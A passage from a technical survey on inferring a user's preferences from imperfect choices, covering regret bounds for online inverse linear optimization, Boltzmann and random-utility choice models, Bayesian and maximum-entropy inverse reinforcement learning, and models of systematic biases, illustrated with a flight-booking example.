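The total regret is −10 dollars, so the recommendations were better for her than her own choices. But the assistant treats its good advice in the third round as an error and moves its estimate further from 30. If she refuses the same offer twice more, the estimate falls to 19.5 and the assistant starts recommending that she decline. Its regret on this offer is then zero, although she loses 30 dollars each time.

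### Faster learning from a user who makes no mistakes

For arbitrary linear losses, no learner can guarantee regret below order √T. A user who always picks her best option gives the learner more information, because each choice rules out part of the space of possible weights. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used this in 2021 to achieve regret of O(n⁴ ln T). Their learner tracks the region that could still contain the true weights and uses its circumcentre as the estimate.

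Gollapudi and colleagues, who studied the same problem independently that year, used the centre of gravity instead and obtained a bound of O(n ln T). They first enlarge the region by 1/T in every direction. Any recommendation that loses the user at least 1/T in utility then cuts the enlarged region's volume by a constant factor. The volume can only shrink by a factor of about Tⁿ, so there are at most about n ln T such rounds. The total loss from all the other rounds is less than 1.

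Both methods need more computation as the record grows, because each round adds a constraint to the region. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the centre-of-gravity method takes at least on the order of n⁵T³ operations per round. With 5 attributes and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per round.

These methods are also vulnerable to user mistakes. When the flight buyer mistakenly turns down the 60-dollar offer while the estimate is 24, the learner discards every value above 24, including the true one.

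Sakaue and colleagues matched the O(n ln T) bound with a method whose cost per round does not depend on T. It is the online Newton step, which keeps an n × n matrix of the directions in which it has already had feedback and takes shorter steps in those directions. They apply it to the loss −ηz + η²z², where z = (θₜ − θ)·(rₜ − xₜ). This loss is zero at the learner's own estimate, and at θ* it is −ηzₜ + η²zₜ². The known guarantee for the online Newton step is that the learner's total loss exceeds that of any fixed θ by at most order n ln T. Taking θ = θ* and dividing by η gives, up to constants,

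Z_T ≤ (n ln T)/η + ηV_T, where V_T is the sum of the zₜ².

If the user's choices are optimal, zₜ is never negative and is at most a number B that depends on the sizes of the weights and options. So zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ, and V_T ≤ B·Z_T. With η = 1/(5B), the last term is at most a fifth of Z_T. Moving it to the left-hand side gives Z_T = O(Bn ln T).

They also proved that some dependence on n is unavoidable. In their example, each of the first n rounds offers a choice about one new attribute, and a coin toss has decided whether the user likes or dislikes it. Earlier rounds contain no information about that toss, so any learner loses B/4 per round on average, or Bn/4 in total. This Ω(n) lower bound left a gap of a factor of ln T between the lower and upper bounds.

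### The bound for suboptimal users

When the user errs, zₜ can be negative and the inequality zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ fails. Sakaue and colleagues replace it with one that includes the size of her error. Let Δ_T be her total suboptimality gap over the T rounds, which is the sum of ℓₜ(θ*). They show that in every round

zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ + 2Bℓₜ(θ*).

If zₜ is not negative, this follows from the old inequality. If it is negative, then zₜ² ≤ B(−zₜ), which we can rewrite as Bzₜ + 2B(−zₜ). It remains to show that −zₜ ≤ ℓₜ(θ*). By definition, −zₜ is θ*·(rₜ − xₜ) minus θₜ·(rₜ − xₜ). The second part is not negative, so −zₜ is at most the amount by which the user would have preferred the recommendation to her own choice. That amount cannot exceed her gap to the best option. Summing over the rounds gives

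V_T ≤ B·Z_T + 2B·Δ_T.

With the fixed step size η = 1/(5B), the online Newton step then has a regret bound with a term proportional to Δ_T. A smaller η would shrink that term but increase (n ln T)/η. The best compromise depends on V_T, which the learner does not know, since it depends on the user's mistakes. Sakaue and colleagues therefore use MetaGrad, an existing algorithm that runs about ln T copies of the online Newton step with different values of η and averages their estimates, giving more weight to copies that have done well. It achieves, up to constants,

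Z_T ≤ √(n ln T · V_T) + Bn ln T,

nearly as well as if it had known the best η from the start.

The last step is the self-bounding argument. Substituting the bound on V_T puts Z_T on both sides, but on the right it appears only under a square root. The inequality has the form Z ≤ √(aZ) + b, where a is of order Bn ln T and b is of order Bn ln T + √(Δ_T·Bn ln T). Since √(aZ) is at most (a + Z)/2, Z is at most a + 2b. Treating B as a constant, the regret is

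O(n ln T + √(Δ_T n ln T)).

If the user makes no mistakes, the second term disappears and the earlier bound returns.

For example, with 5 attributes, 10,000 rounds, an average gap of 0.1 per round and all constants set to 1, Δ_T is 1,000 and n ln T is about 46. The bound is then 46 + √(1,000 × 46), or about 261, which is 0.026 per round. A bound linear in Δ_T would be at least 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and its average would stay at or above 0.1 however many rounds there were.

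However, plain gradient descent has a bound of √T, which is only 100 here. The 2025 bound is lower than that only if the average gap is below about 0.006, so it helps mainly with users who choose almost perfectly. MetaGrad also has a general guarantee of order √T ln ln T, which is only slightly worse than gradient descent's bound even when the user errs often.

Sakaue and colleagues also show that if offers and choices come independently from a fixed distribution, the average of the learner's estimates has an expected suboptimality loss that exceeds the true weights' loss by an amount that shrinks to zero. The estimates need not approach the true weights, since other weights may have a lower loss, as 25 dollars an hour did for the flight buyer.

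### What the benchmark leaves out

All these bounds compare the recommendations with what the user actually chose. Regret against the best available options is R_T + Δ_T, because it also includes the user's own losses. In the numerical example, this raises the bound from 261 to 1,261.

The extra term arises because the analysis assumes nothing about her errors. Sakaue and colleagues point out that the learner can't learn anything about a user's utility if she picks zero in every round regardless of it. Suppose the flight buyer always leaves the slow flight selected because it is the default. An assistant that always recommends the slow flight then has zero regret by this measure, but its losses relative to her best options can grow in proportion to the number of flights. Low regret therefore means good recommendations only if the user chooses well.

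### Bounds that stop growing

A bound of n ln T still allows the total loss to grow without limit, though slowly. Gollapudi and colleagues had a bound that did not depend on T, but it was exponential in n. Several results in 2026 removed the ln T factor without making the bound exponential in n. They differ in which options they allow and how much user error they tolerate.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) assumes that the options form an M-convex set. Roughly, the user can get from any option to any other by swapping one unit at a time without leaving the set. For example, the options could be all the ways to pick three talks out of five at a conference. If the user picks talk A when she could have swapped it for talk B, she values A more. Each wrong recommendation reveals the order of at least one new pair of talks,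 and 20 talks form 190 pairs, so the learner can make at most 190 mistakes. If the learner places its estimate at the centre of gravity of the weights that fit the known pairs, the maximum falls to about 92, and in general to order n log n for n talks.

These comparisons also help the learner detect errors. If they imply that she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no two talks are worth the same to her, at least one choice was a mistake. The learner then discards its comparisons and starts again. If C rounds contain a mistake, it restarts at most C times, so its total regret is O((C + 1)n log n). It does not need to know C in advance.

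This bound depends on the number of mistakes, not their size. A user who loses a cent in every round makes T mistakes, which makes the bound useless. The bound is also weak if she makes 1,000 mistakes of size 1 in 10,000 rounds. With n = 5 and constants set to 1, it is about 8,000, while the learner could lose at most about 10,000.

Dewasurendra removed the restriction on the options and achieved O(n) regret for arbitrary sets. As Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, this method covers the space of possible utilities at many scales, turns each element of the cover into a test that accepts or rejects options, and recommends the option with the most weighted votes. That option need not be the best under any single set of weights, so the method gives good recommendations without producing an estimate of the utility. The method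 tolerates suboptimal choices, but its regret bound then includes a multiple of the user's total suboptimality.

The obstacle is the amount of computation the vote requires. According to *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026), the method keeps up to ⌈log₂ T⌉(12T)ⁿ voting weights for n attributes and T rounds. With 5 attributes and 10,000 rounds, it keeps up to about 3 × 10²⁶ weights.

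Kitaoka's own result needs much less computation but assumes more about the user's choices. It requires a uniform margin, meaning that under some set of weights, not necessarily the true one, her choice beats every rival option by at least a fixed amount in every situation. Such a margin exists whenever the options come in whole units and her best option is always unique. The learner then makes only finitely many mistakes, because it updates only when it is wrong and the margin limits how often that can happen. For integer problems whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, the regret grows as n², times a factor for the range of the options, and does not depend on T.

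The online Newton step already keeps its estimate unchanged when the recommendation matches the choice, so here Kitaoka improves the analysis of an existing algorithm. The theory assumes that every choice is optimal, so it does not apply to the flight buyer.

### Efficient methods and imperfect users

Cai and colleagues found the first efficient method with O(n) regret for arbitrary options. Like the online Newton step, it shortens its steps in familiar directions. The squared step lengths in the older analyses can add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is where the ln T comes from. Cai and colleagues rescale the update so that in one dimension they add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which stays below a fixed limit for any T.

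The proof requires only that the user's choice be at least as good for her as the recommendation, so a mistake the learner would also have made doesn't weaken the guarantee. If she sometimes does worse than the recommendation, and these shortfalls total at most E, the regret is O(n + E). But the learner must know a cap on E in advance. The finite sum that removes the logarithm also limits how far the estimate can move, so early mistakes could push it too far away to return, even if the user makes no more mistakes.

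A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) removed this weakness. Its learner undoes an earlier shortening of its steps once the estimate has moved far enough from where the shortening occurred. This lets the learner recover from early mistakes without knowing E. It also reduces the regret to O(√n) for a user who makes no mistakes and to O(√n + E) otherwise. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) had already reached √n, but its method was randomized, had no polynomial bound on its running time, and assumed optimal choices.

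A regret of √n is consistent with the lower bound of n because the two use different scales. In the newer papers, the user's weights and every option have length at most 1. If she cares equally about n attributes, each has a weight of 1/√n, and n wrong guesses add about √n to the regret. In the 2025 example, the options were about √n times as large. On the newer scale, √n is optimal, and Gupta and colleagues prove a bound of 13√n. For 5 attributes, this limits the total regret to about 29 over any number of rounds.

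AI systems found both proofs. Cogentic, an agentic system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro, obtained the main result of Cai and colleagues with no human input beyond the initial prompt. Colosseum, which runs on Gemini 4, found the other proof, which Gupta and colleagues published with a version checked in the proof language Lean.

The strongest guarantee for suboptimal users so far came in November 2026. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, combines the cancellation idea with a mixture of learners tuned to different levels of error, as in MetaGrad. The regret against the user's actual choices is

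O(√n + n^(1/4)·√Δ_T),

with no ln T and no need to know Δ_T. In the earlier example, with constants again set to 1, this comes to about 50 instead of 261. It also stays below gradient descent's 100 until the average gap reaches about 0.43, so it covers users who make substantial mistakes. These comparisons are rough, because the true constants differ between methods.

| Method | Order of the regret | Suboptimal choices |
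|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Bärmann and colleagues) | √T | Any, with the same bound |
| MetaGrad (Sakaue and colleagues) | n ln T + √(Δ_T n ln T) | Any |
| Centre of gravity with restarts (Oki and Sakaue) | (C + 1)n log n, M-convex sets only | In C rounds, C unknown |
| Weighted vote (Dewasurendra) | n, plus a multiple of Δ_T | Any, at exponential cost |
| Skipped updates (Kitaoka) | n² times the range of the options | None |
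| Rescaled steps (Cai and colleagues) | n + E | Total failure E, with a known cap |
| Cancelled shortenings (Gupta and colleagues) | √n + E | Total failure E, unknown |
| Mixture of learners (Sakaue) | √n + n^(1/4)·√Δ_T | Any |

### Doing better than the user

With a stronger assumption about the user's errors, a learner can do more than match her choices. Sakaue applies the November algorithm to a related problem called contextual search, in which the learner estimates what an option is worth to the user and she says whether that figure is too high or too low. If each answer is wrong with probability p < 1/2, independently of the others, the learner's total expected error against the true values is O(√n/(1 − 2p)²), where n is the number of attributes. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, even though the user keeps making mistakes. For 5 attributes and answers that are wrong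 a fifth of the time, it is about 6 with constants set to 1.

This works only because the errors are random. A systematic bias, such as ignoring layovers, would not average out. The theorem also requires her to be right more often than wrong by a fixed margin, even when the learner's figure is within a cent of the true value. Under the Boltzmann model, she would be right only slightly more than half the time in such a close comparison, so the guarantee does not apply.

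## Treating the user's errors as random noise

A bound on the user's errors is a crude assumption. With δ = 30 dollars, the learner treats a 29-dollar mistake the same as a one-cent mistake, and a 31-dollar mistake as impossible. A traveller who rushes through a booking page may miss a saving of 2 dollars, but she will probably notice one of 200. Many researchers therefore assume that the user can make any mistake, but that larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. A single large mistake then makes the true utility look less likely without ruling it out.

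The Boltzmann model turns this into a formula. If option k is worth Vₖ to the user, she picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / S, where S is the sum of exp(βVₖ) over all the options.

When β is zero she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably.

### Where the formula comes from

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled people's judgements with random utility. Each time the user chooses, option k has a momentary utility Vₖ + εₖ, where εₖ is a random disturbance, and she picks the option whose momentary utility is highest. Suppose the disturbances are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution:

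P(εₖ ≤ y) = exp(−e^(−βy)).

Option i wins with a momentary utility of u if it takes that value and every other option falls below it. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others gives

β · e^(βVᵢ) · e^(−βu) · exp(−S·e^(−βu)).

Integrating over u gives the total probability that option i wins. The substitution x = e^(−βu) turns the integral into e^(βVᵢ) times the integral of exp(−Sx) from zero to infinity. The latter equals 1/S, so the probability is e^(βVᵢ)/S, which is the Boltzmann formula. McFadden notes that if the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, no other distribution produces this formula.

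Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom, which says that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It is now the standard way to interpret the feedback used to train language models, where people say which of two answers they prefer.

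Luce's axiom has a well-known flaw, which Debreu pointed out in 1960. In McFadden's version of the example, people are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony. If the shop adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour, half of them should still choose the pony, but the formula predicts that a third will choose each option. A learner that uses the formula can therefore infer a strong preference when the list of options merely contains many near-duplicates.

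More fundamentally, the disturbance need not be an error. McFadden observes that a person who draws a new utility function for each choice is mathematically equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities, each of whom chooses perfectly. In the flight example, ε could be the buyer's haste or her dislike of five o'clock departures. The formula is the same in both cases, so the learner's designer decides whether to call the disturbance a mistake.

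### The flight buyer's likelihood

Let β be 0.05 per dollar, so that an option worth 20 dollars more is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen. If the buyer's time is worth w = 30 dollars an hour, the model assigns a probability of 73% to each of her 100-dollar purchase and her 80-dollar refusal, and 18% to her mistaken 60-dollar refusal. The product, about 9.7%, is the likelihood of w = 30. The likelihood peaks at 13.3%, when w ≈ 23.8.

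Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities that she buys each of the three faster flights. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

4p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ = 4.

The left-hand side is the expected number of hours she buys under the model, and the right-hand side is the number she bought. The two sides are equal at w = 23.8, where the three probabilities are 44%, 16% and 64%.

| β per dollar | Most likely w | Likelihood of w = 30, relative to the peak |
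|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.6 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 23.8 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 24.0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 0.1% |

As β grows, the log-likelihood approaches −β times the total suboptimality loss, so the estimate approaches 25 dollars, the value that minimizes that loss. When β is small, choices are close to coin tosses, which would buy 4.5 hours on average, so w has to fall a long way to bring the average down to 4. The last column matters more than the estimate. Assuming β = 0.05 leaves the true value plausible, but assuming β = 0.5 makes it about a thousand times less likely than 24.5.

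### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A single best estimate does not show how wide the range of plausible utilities is. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps the whole range by starting with a prior distribution over reward functions and multiplying it by the likelihood of the user's actions. In state s, the likelihood of action a is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the expected total reward if she takes a and acts optimally from then on. Ramachandran and Amir assume that her policy does not change over time, so they can multiply the likelihoods of separate actions as if the actions were independent.

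The prior can reflect knowledge about the task. A Laplace distribution, which is concentrated around zero, is suitable if most states probably have no reward. With that prior and a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average of the posterior distribution instead. The average has the smallest expected squared error, and the optimal policy for the average reward also does best on average over all plausible rewards, because a fixed policy's expected total is a linear function of the rewards. In the flight example, with β = 0.05 and a uniform prior from 0 to 60 dollars an hour, the average is 23.8 dollars an hour, with a standard deviation of about 9. An assistant should book a flight that saves 3 hours for 66 dollars, because the expected gain is about 5 dollars.

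Nobody can calculate this average exactly for larger problems, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. After each step they update the optimal policy for the current reward, which usually takes only a small change. They tested the method in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, on simulated agents that either had not finished learning or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were much closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes the user makes no errors.

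### Noise over whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a Boltzmann formula from a different direction. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method matches the user's feature counts, which for a driver might be miles of interstate and number of left turns. When the user is suboptimal, many different mixtures of behaviour match her counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it spreads probability over paths as evenly as the match allows. In a deterministic environment, this gives

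P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where f lists the path's feature counts, θ lists the reward weights and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. The weights absorb β.

The log-likelihood of an observed path is θ·f − log Z(θ). The slope of log Z(θ) is the average feature count under the model, so the gradient is simply

observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

If drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the learner lowers the weight on left turns. The hours condition in the flight example is this rule with one feature. When the environment is deterministic, following the gradient leads to the best fit. At the best fit, the model's average feature counts match the user's, so the model gets as much reward on average as she does, whatever her true weights on those features are.

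In Bayesian IRL, by contrast, the noise enters at each action. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One road out of A leads directly to B, and the other forks into two routes. If the noise applies to whole paths, each route has a probability of one third. If it applies to each action, the direct road has a probability of one half and the other two routes have a quarter each, and the probabilities change for the return trip. With noise over actions, the best policy may not be the most probable one. Noise over paths also has a drawback, because it makes the forking road twice as likely as the direct one just because it forks, as happened with the second bicycle. And when chance affects where actions lead, nobody can choose a whole path in advance. The 2008 method then relies on an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on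 behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403.

| Model | Distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
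| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin, no noise model | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noise over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Modeling noise over paths gave the best results on every measure, but only slightly better than modeling noise over actions. Like the Berkeley thermostat test, this is evidence only about prediction.

### Rationality and the scale of utility

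The Boltzmann formula contains β and utility only as a product. If every utility doubles and β halves, every probability stays the same, so no amount of data from one setting can separate them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers the rewards of competing players, notes that a very rational player in a low-stakes game looks just like a very irrational player in a high-stakes game. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that analysts usually set β to 1 and estimate the products, but warns that the scale still exists when they apply the model. If they assume β is the same in every setting, someone who chooses carefully at home and hastily at the airport will seem to care less about everything at the airport.

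The ambiguity disappears if the scale of utility is known. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) models people who each have their own β and compare outcomes that include payments. Utility is measured in money, so the coefficient on the payment is β. Similarly, a worked example of travel choices from the Swiss university EPFL fixes the coefficient on cost at −1 and estimates a separate scale for each of two groups of travellers. In the Bayesian version, from the documentation of the choice-modelling software Biogeme, these scales are about 0.36 and 1.49. The second group's choices follow the modelled utility about four times as closely, but the first group may just have more varied tastes that the model omits.

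Dollars fix the scale in the flight example too, but three choices contain little information about β. The best joint fit is β ≈ 0.03 and w ≈ 23, which gives her choices a probability of 14.0%, compared with 12.5% if she had chosen by coin toss.

*Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats β as a score for how consistently a person decides. Comparing two people's scores makes sense only if their utilities are on the same scale. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the person cared less about the task.

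Collecting several kinds of feedback from one user also helps. If she both demonstrates a task and compares finished attempts, the same utility underlies both, so any difference in the fitted scale must come from β. The learner still can't determine the individual values of β, but it can use their ratio to decide how much to trust each kind of feedback.

### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

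Researchers often leave β at 1 for all feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects reward inference. Their simulated users moved around a grid of 100 coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer how much reward each of four colours carried. Users gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, and emergency stops, where the user halts a robot at a point she chooses. To estimate β, the learner first made five queries for each of four known reward functions. It then inferred the unknown reward from five more queries.

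The estimates of β were accurate, with an average error of about 0.05. The rewards inferred with them were about as good as those inferred with the true β. For very noisy users, the default β of 1 was far too high, and the learner did much worse with it.

Assuming too low a β did much less harm. Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry by showing that if the user's choice falls short of the best option by some gap, its likelihood under the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap). For the flight buyer's 30-dollar slip, this limit is 22% at β = 0.05 and about 3 in 10 million at β = 0.5. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a newer algorithm. With few demonstrations, assuming a lower β than the true one gave the best results, but the advantage faded as the data grew.

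The value of β also determines which feedback is worth asking for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high, because the user selects a demonstration from all possible paths. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, even though users were equally noisy in both. A noisy demonstrator often ends up on a path that contains little information about her reward, whereas a comparison can limit her to two paths that differ in a useful way. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the environments in which demonstrations should reveal most about the reward, but uses a preset β. If that value is wrong, the learner may ask for the wrong demonstrations.

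Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. Estimating β from four of the rewards helped the learner infer the fifth from demonstrations, but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the experimenters told people which reward to pursue. An assistant can't usually do that, so it would have to estimate β and the utility together.

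### Letting β vary

People make more mistakes in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state, so that a user can be reliable on familiar roads and erratic at a confusing junction. This makes the scale problem worse, because only the product of reward and β(s) affects behaviour. If the learner observes only one person, her erratic behaviour in a state could mean either that the state is hard for her or that it is unimportant to her. Lerner hopes to separate reward from β(s) by observing several people with the same goal, but reports only a preliminary test on simulated agents and says the planned experiments did not take place.

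Two methods use outside knowledge to decide where β should vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each comparison of language model outputs, so that the choices most likely to reflect a bias count for less. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot uses a separate β for each feature of each question. A value of zero means the person ignores that feature, much as the flight buyer may ignore layovers. The robot sets these values before it asks, so the method depends on correctly guessing what the person will notice.

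*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the user already knows what she likes. She makes Boltzmann choices based on her own estimate of the reward. The estimate's total error over T choices grows more slowly than T, so its average error shrinks to zero. β stays constant, so her choices improve only because her estimate does.

### Errors that repeat

The main objection to all these methods is that they treat a user's errors as independent. Suppose the airline offers the 60-dollar flight ten times. If the buyer's errors are random, with w = 30 and β = 0.05, she takes it about eight times, and a learner that is also given her other two choices estimates w at 30. If she ignores layovers, she refuses all ten times. The learner treats the refusals as ten separate pieces of evidence, and its estimate falls to about 7 dollars an hour. If it counted them as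 one repeated decision, its estimate would stay at 23.8 dollars an hour.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, build this kind of consistency into the model. In their example, a commuter takes route A for four days although route B is shorter. If the learner knows that she only wants to reach the office, the usual Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because under independent noise her past choices are irrelevant. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the formula to policies:

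P(policy) ∝ exp(β × the policy's expected total reward).

The user in effect draws one policy and keeps to it. She is more likely to draw a good policy than a bad one, but each action is now evidence about which policy she drew, so the model soon predicts that she will take route A.

The space of policies is too large to search directly, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a random input into a policy, with an objective that favours high reward and variety. They then simulate thousands of runs and train a second network on them to predict each action from the earlier ones. None of this requires human data if the reward is known.

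The model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the usual Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other players, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt. A robot trained with the policy version also worked better with a simulated human partner than one trained with the usual model. Oddly, giving the robot a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference.

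Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model can't recover an unknown reward if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. Their argument seriously challenges the usual Boltzmann model, but they did not test their own model on reward inference. Its flexibility could make that task harder, since a habit and a preference can both explain why someone keeps taking the same route.

Defenders of the usual model reply that it needs little data, works in new environments and can partly compensate for a systematic bias if the learner estimates β. Ghosal and colleagues simulated users who were both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moment of an experience. On a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than random, the learner's regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the estimated one. A learner that knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05. But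 estimating β did not help when users were too optimistic about chance events. When the optimism was extreme, every candidate reward explained their behaviour about equally badly.

A low β is also a less reliable safeguard than those simulations suggest. The rewards there all had the same overall size, so the learner couldn't explain consistent behaviour by exaggerating them, as it can in the flight example. After ten identical refusals, a learner that assumes β = 0.5 estimates w at about 19, while one that makes the more cautious assumption of β = 0.05 arrives at the estimate of 7. The second learner expects more noise, so it needs a more extreme utility to explain why the buyer never took the flight.

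## Modelling the user's systematic biases

If the learner knows which mistake the flight buyer keeps making, her ten refusals no longer mislead it. If she ignores layovers, she counts the 60-dollar flight as saving only an hour and a half, so each refusal implies only that w is at most 40 dollars an hour. If the other two flights save only time in the air, her choices no longer conflict and together put w between 25 and 40. If the learner also allows for Boltzmann noise, knowing about the bias raises its estimate of w after the ten refusals from about 19 to about 29 at β = 0.5, and from about 7 to about 20 at β = 0.05.

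The general method is to model how a utility leads to choices, including the user's systematic errors, and then find the utility for which the model would produce the user's actual choices. This helps most when the goal is to learn the utility itself rather than to predict choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they want.

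### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model users who have false beliefs and who discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly she discounts. If k = 1 and each step is a day, she values 110 dollars in 31 days more than 100 dollars in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, the 100 dollars is available immediately and is worth 100 to her, while the 110 dollars is still a day away and is worth only 55, so she now prefers the 100 dollars.

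In their model, the value of taking action a in state s, seen from d steps away, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

and she picks actions by the Boltzmann formula with EU in place of utility. When she acts, d is zero. What remains is how she predicts her own next action a′. A naive planner expects her future self to weigh the options as she does today. A sophisticated planner knows that her future self will start again from d = 0 and may give in to temptation.

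Their main example is a person walking to lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Suppose that k = 1 and a donut is worth 10 to her. The nearer branch is 5 steps away and the farther branch is 6. The café is 8 steps away, on a route that passes the farther branch. She sets out for the café but goes into the farther branch instead.

No optimal planner would do this. If she preferred donuts, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she preferred the café, she would have kept walking. But a naive planner might do it. Let V be the value of the café. She set out for the café, so V/9 must be more than 10/6, which means V is above 15. She stopped at the shop door, with the café 2 steps further on, so V/3 must be less than 10, which means V is below 30. The learner concludes that she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist a donut when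 she is at the shop door.

A sophisticated planner with V = 20 would foresee this and avoid the shop. If a detour takes her to the café in 10 steps, she values the detour at 20/11, or about 1.8, which is more than the 1.7 she expects from the nearer donut branch. The detour is therefore evidence both that she wants the café and that donuts tempt her.

Eating at the donut shop could also mean that she was heading for a noodle shop on that route and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues' learner allows for such explanations by computing a joint posterior over her utilities, her beliefs, k, β, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of hyperbolic discounting. Given one person's two meals at the donut shop and one at the café, it assigned a probability of 59% to her preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the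 café visit as noise.

They compared these inferences with those made by people. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café on other days rated several explanations of her route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. In another, people knew nothing about her habits or beliefs and wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds matched the learner's top three. Here, both people and the learner favoured explanations based on false beliefs and simple preferences over those based on temptation. In a third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% thought she preferred the café.

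The margin of error is 7 points, so that last figure is hard to distinguish from an even split. The walkers are also imaginary, so nobody could check what they wanted, and the experiments instead compare the learner's inferences with those of human judges, who might make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. The model also depends on a value judgement, because it treats a walker's undiscounted utility as her preference and the pull of the donut as a bias.

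### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Some users plan well but are wrong about what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that the user makes Boltzmann choices that are nearly optimal in the world as she imagines it. The learner first infers her beliefs about the effects of her actions from her behaviour on tasks with known rewards. It then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants on other tasks.

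To fit the beliefs, the learner minimizes

−(sum of log π(a | s) over her observed actions) + (ρ/2) × (sum of δ(s, a)²),

where π is the Boltzmann policy for the learner's estimate of her action values, and δ is the amount by which those values violate a softened Bellman equation under her supposed beliefs. The first part favours values that explain her actions. The second, weighted by ρ, forces the values to follow from some consistent picture of the world.

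A learner can't work out what a user believes about the effects of her actions from a single task. If it has only seen her head for one target, it can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use many tasks with different targets. They also tried restricting the user's possible beliefs to outcomes that some action could really bring about. This helped when her mistaken beliefs were the same everywhere, but not reliably when they varied from place to place.

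In simulations, a user had scrambled beliefs about the controls, so she might press "left" expecting to go down. Standard IRL inferred the wrong rewards from her behaviour, while IRL with the learned beliefs inferred accurate ones. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards, which shows how much those tasks contribute.

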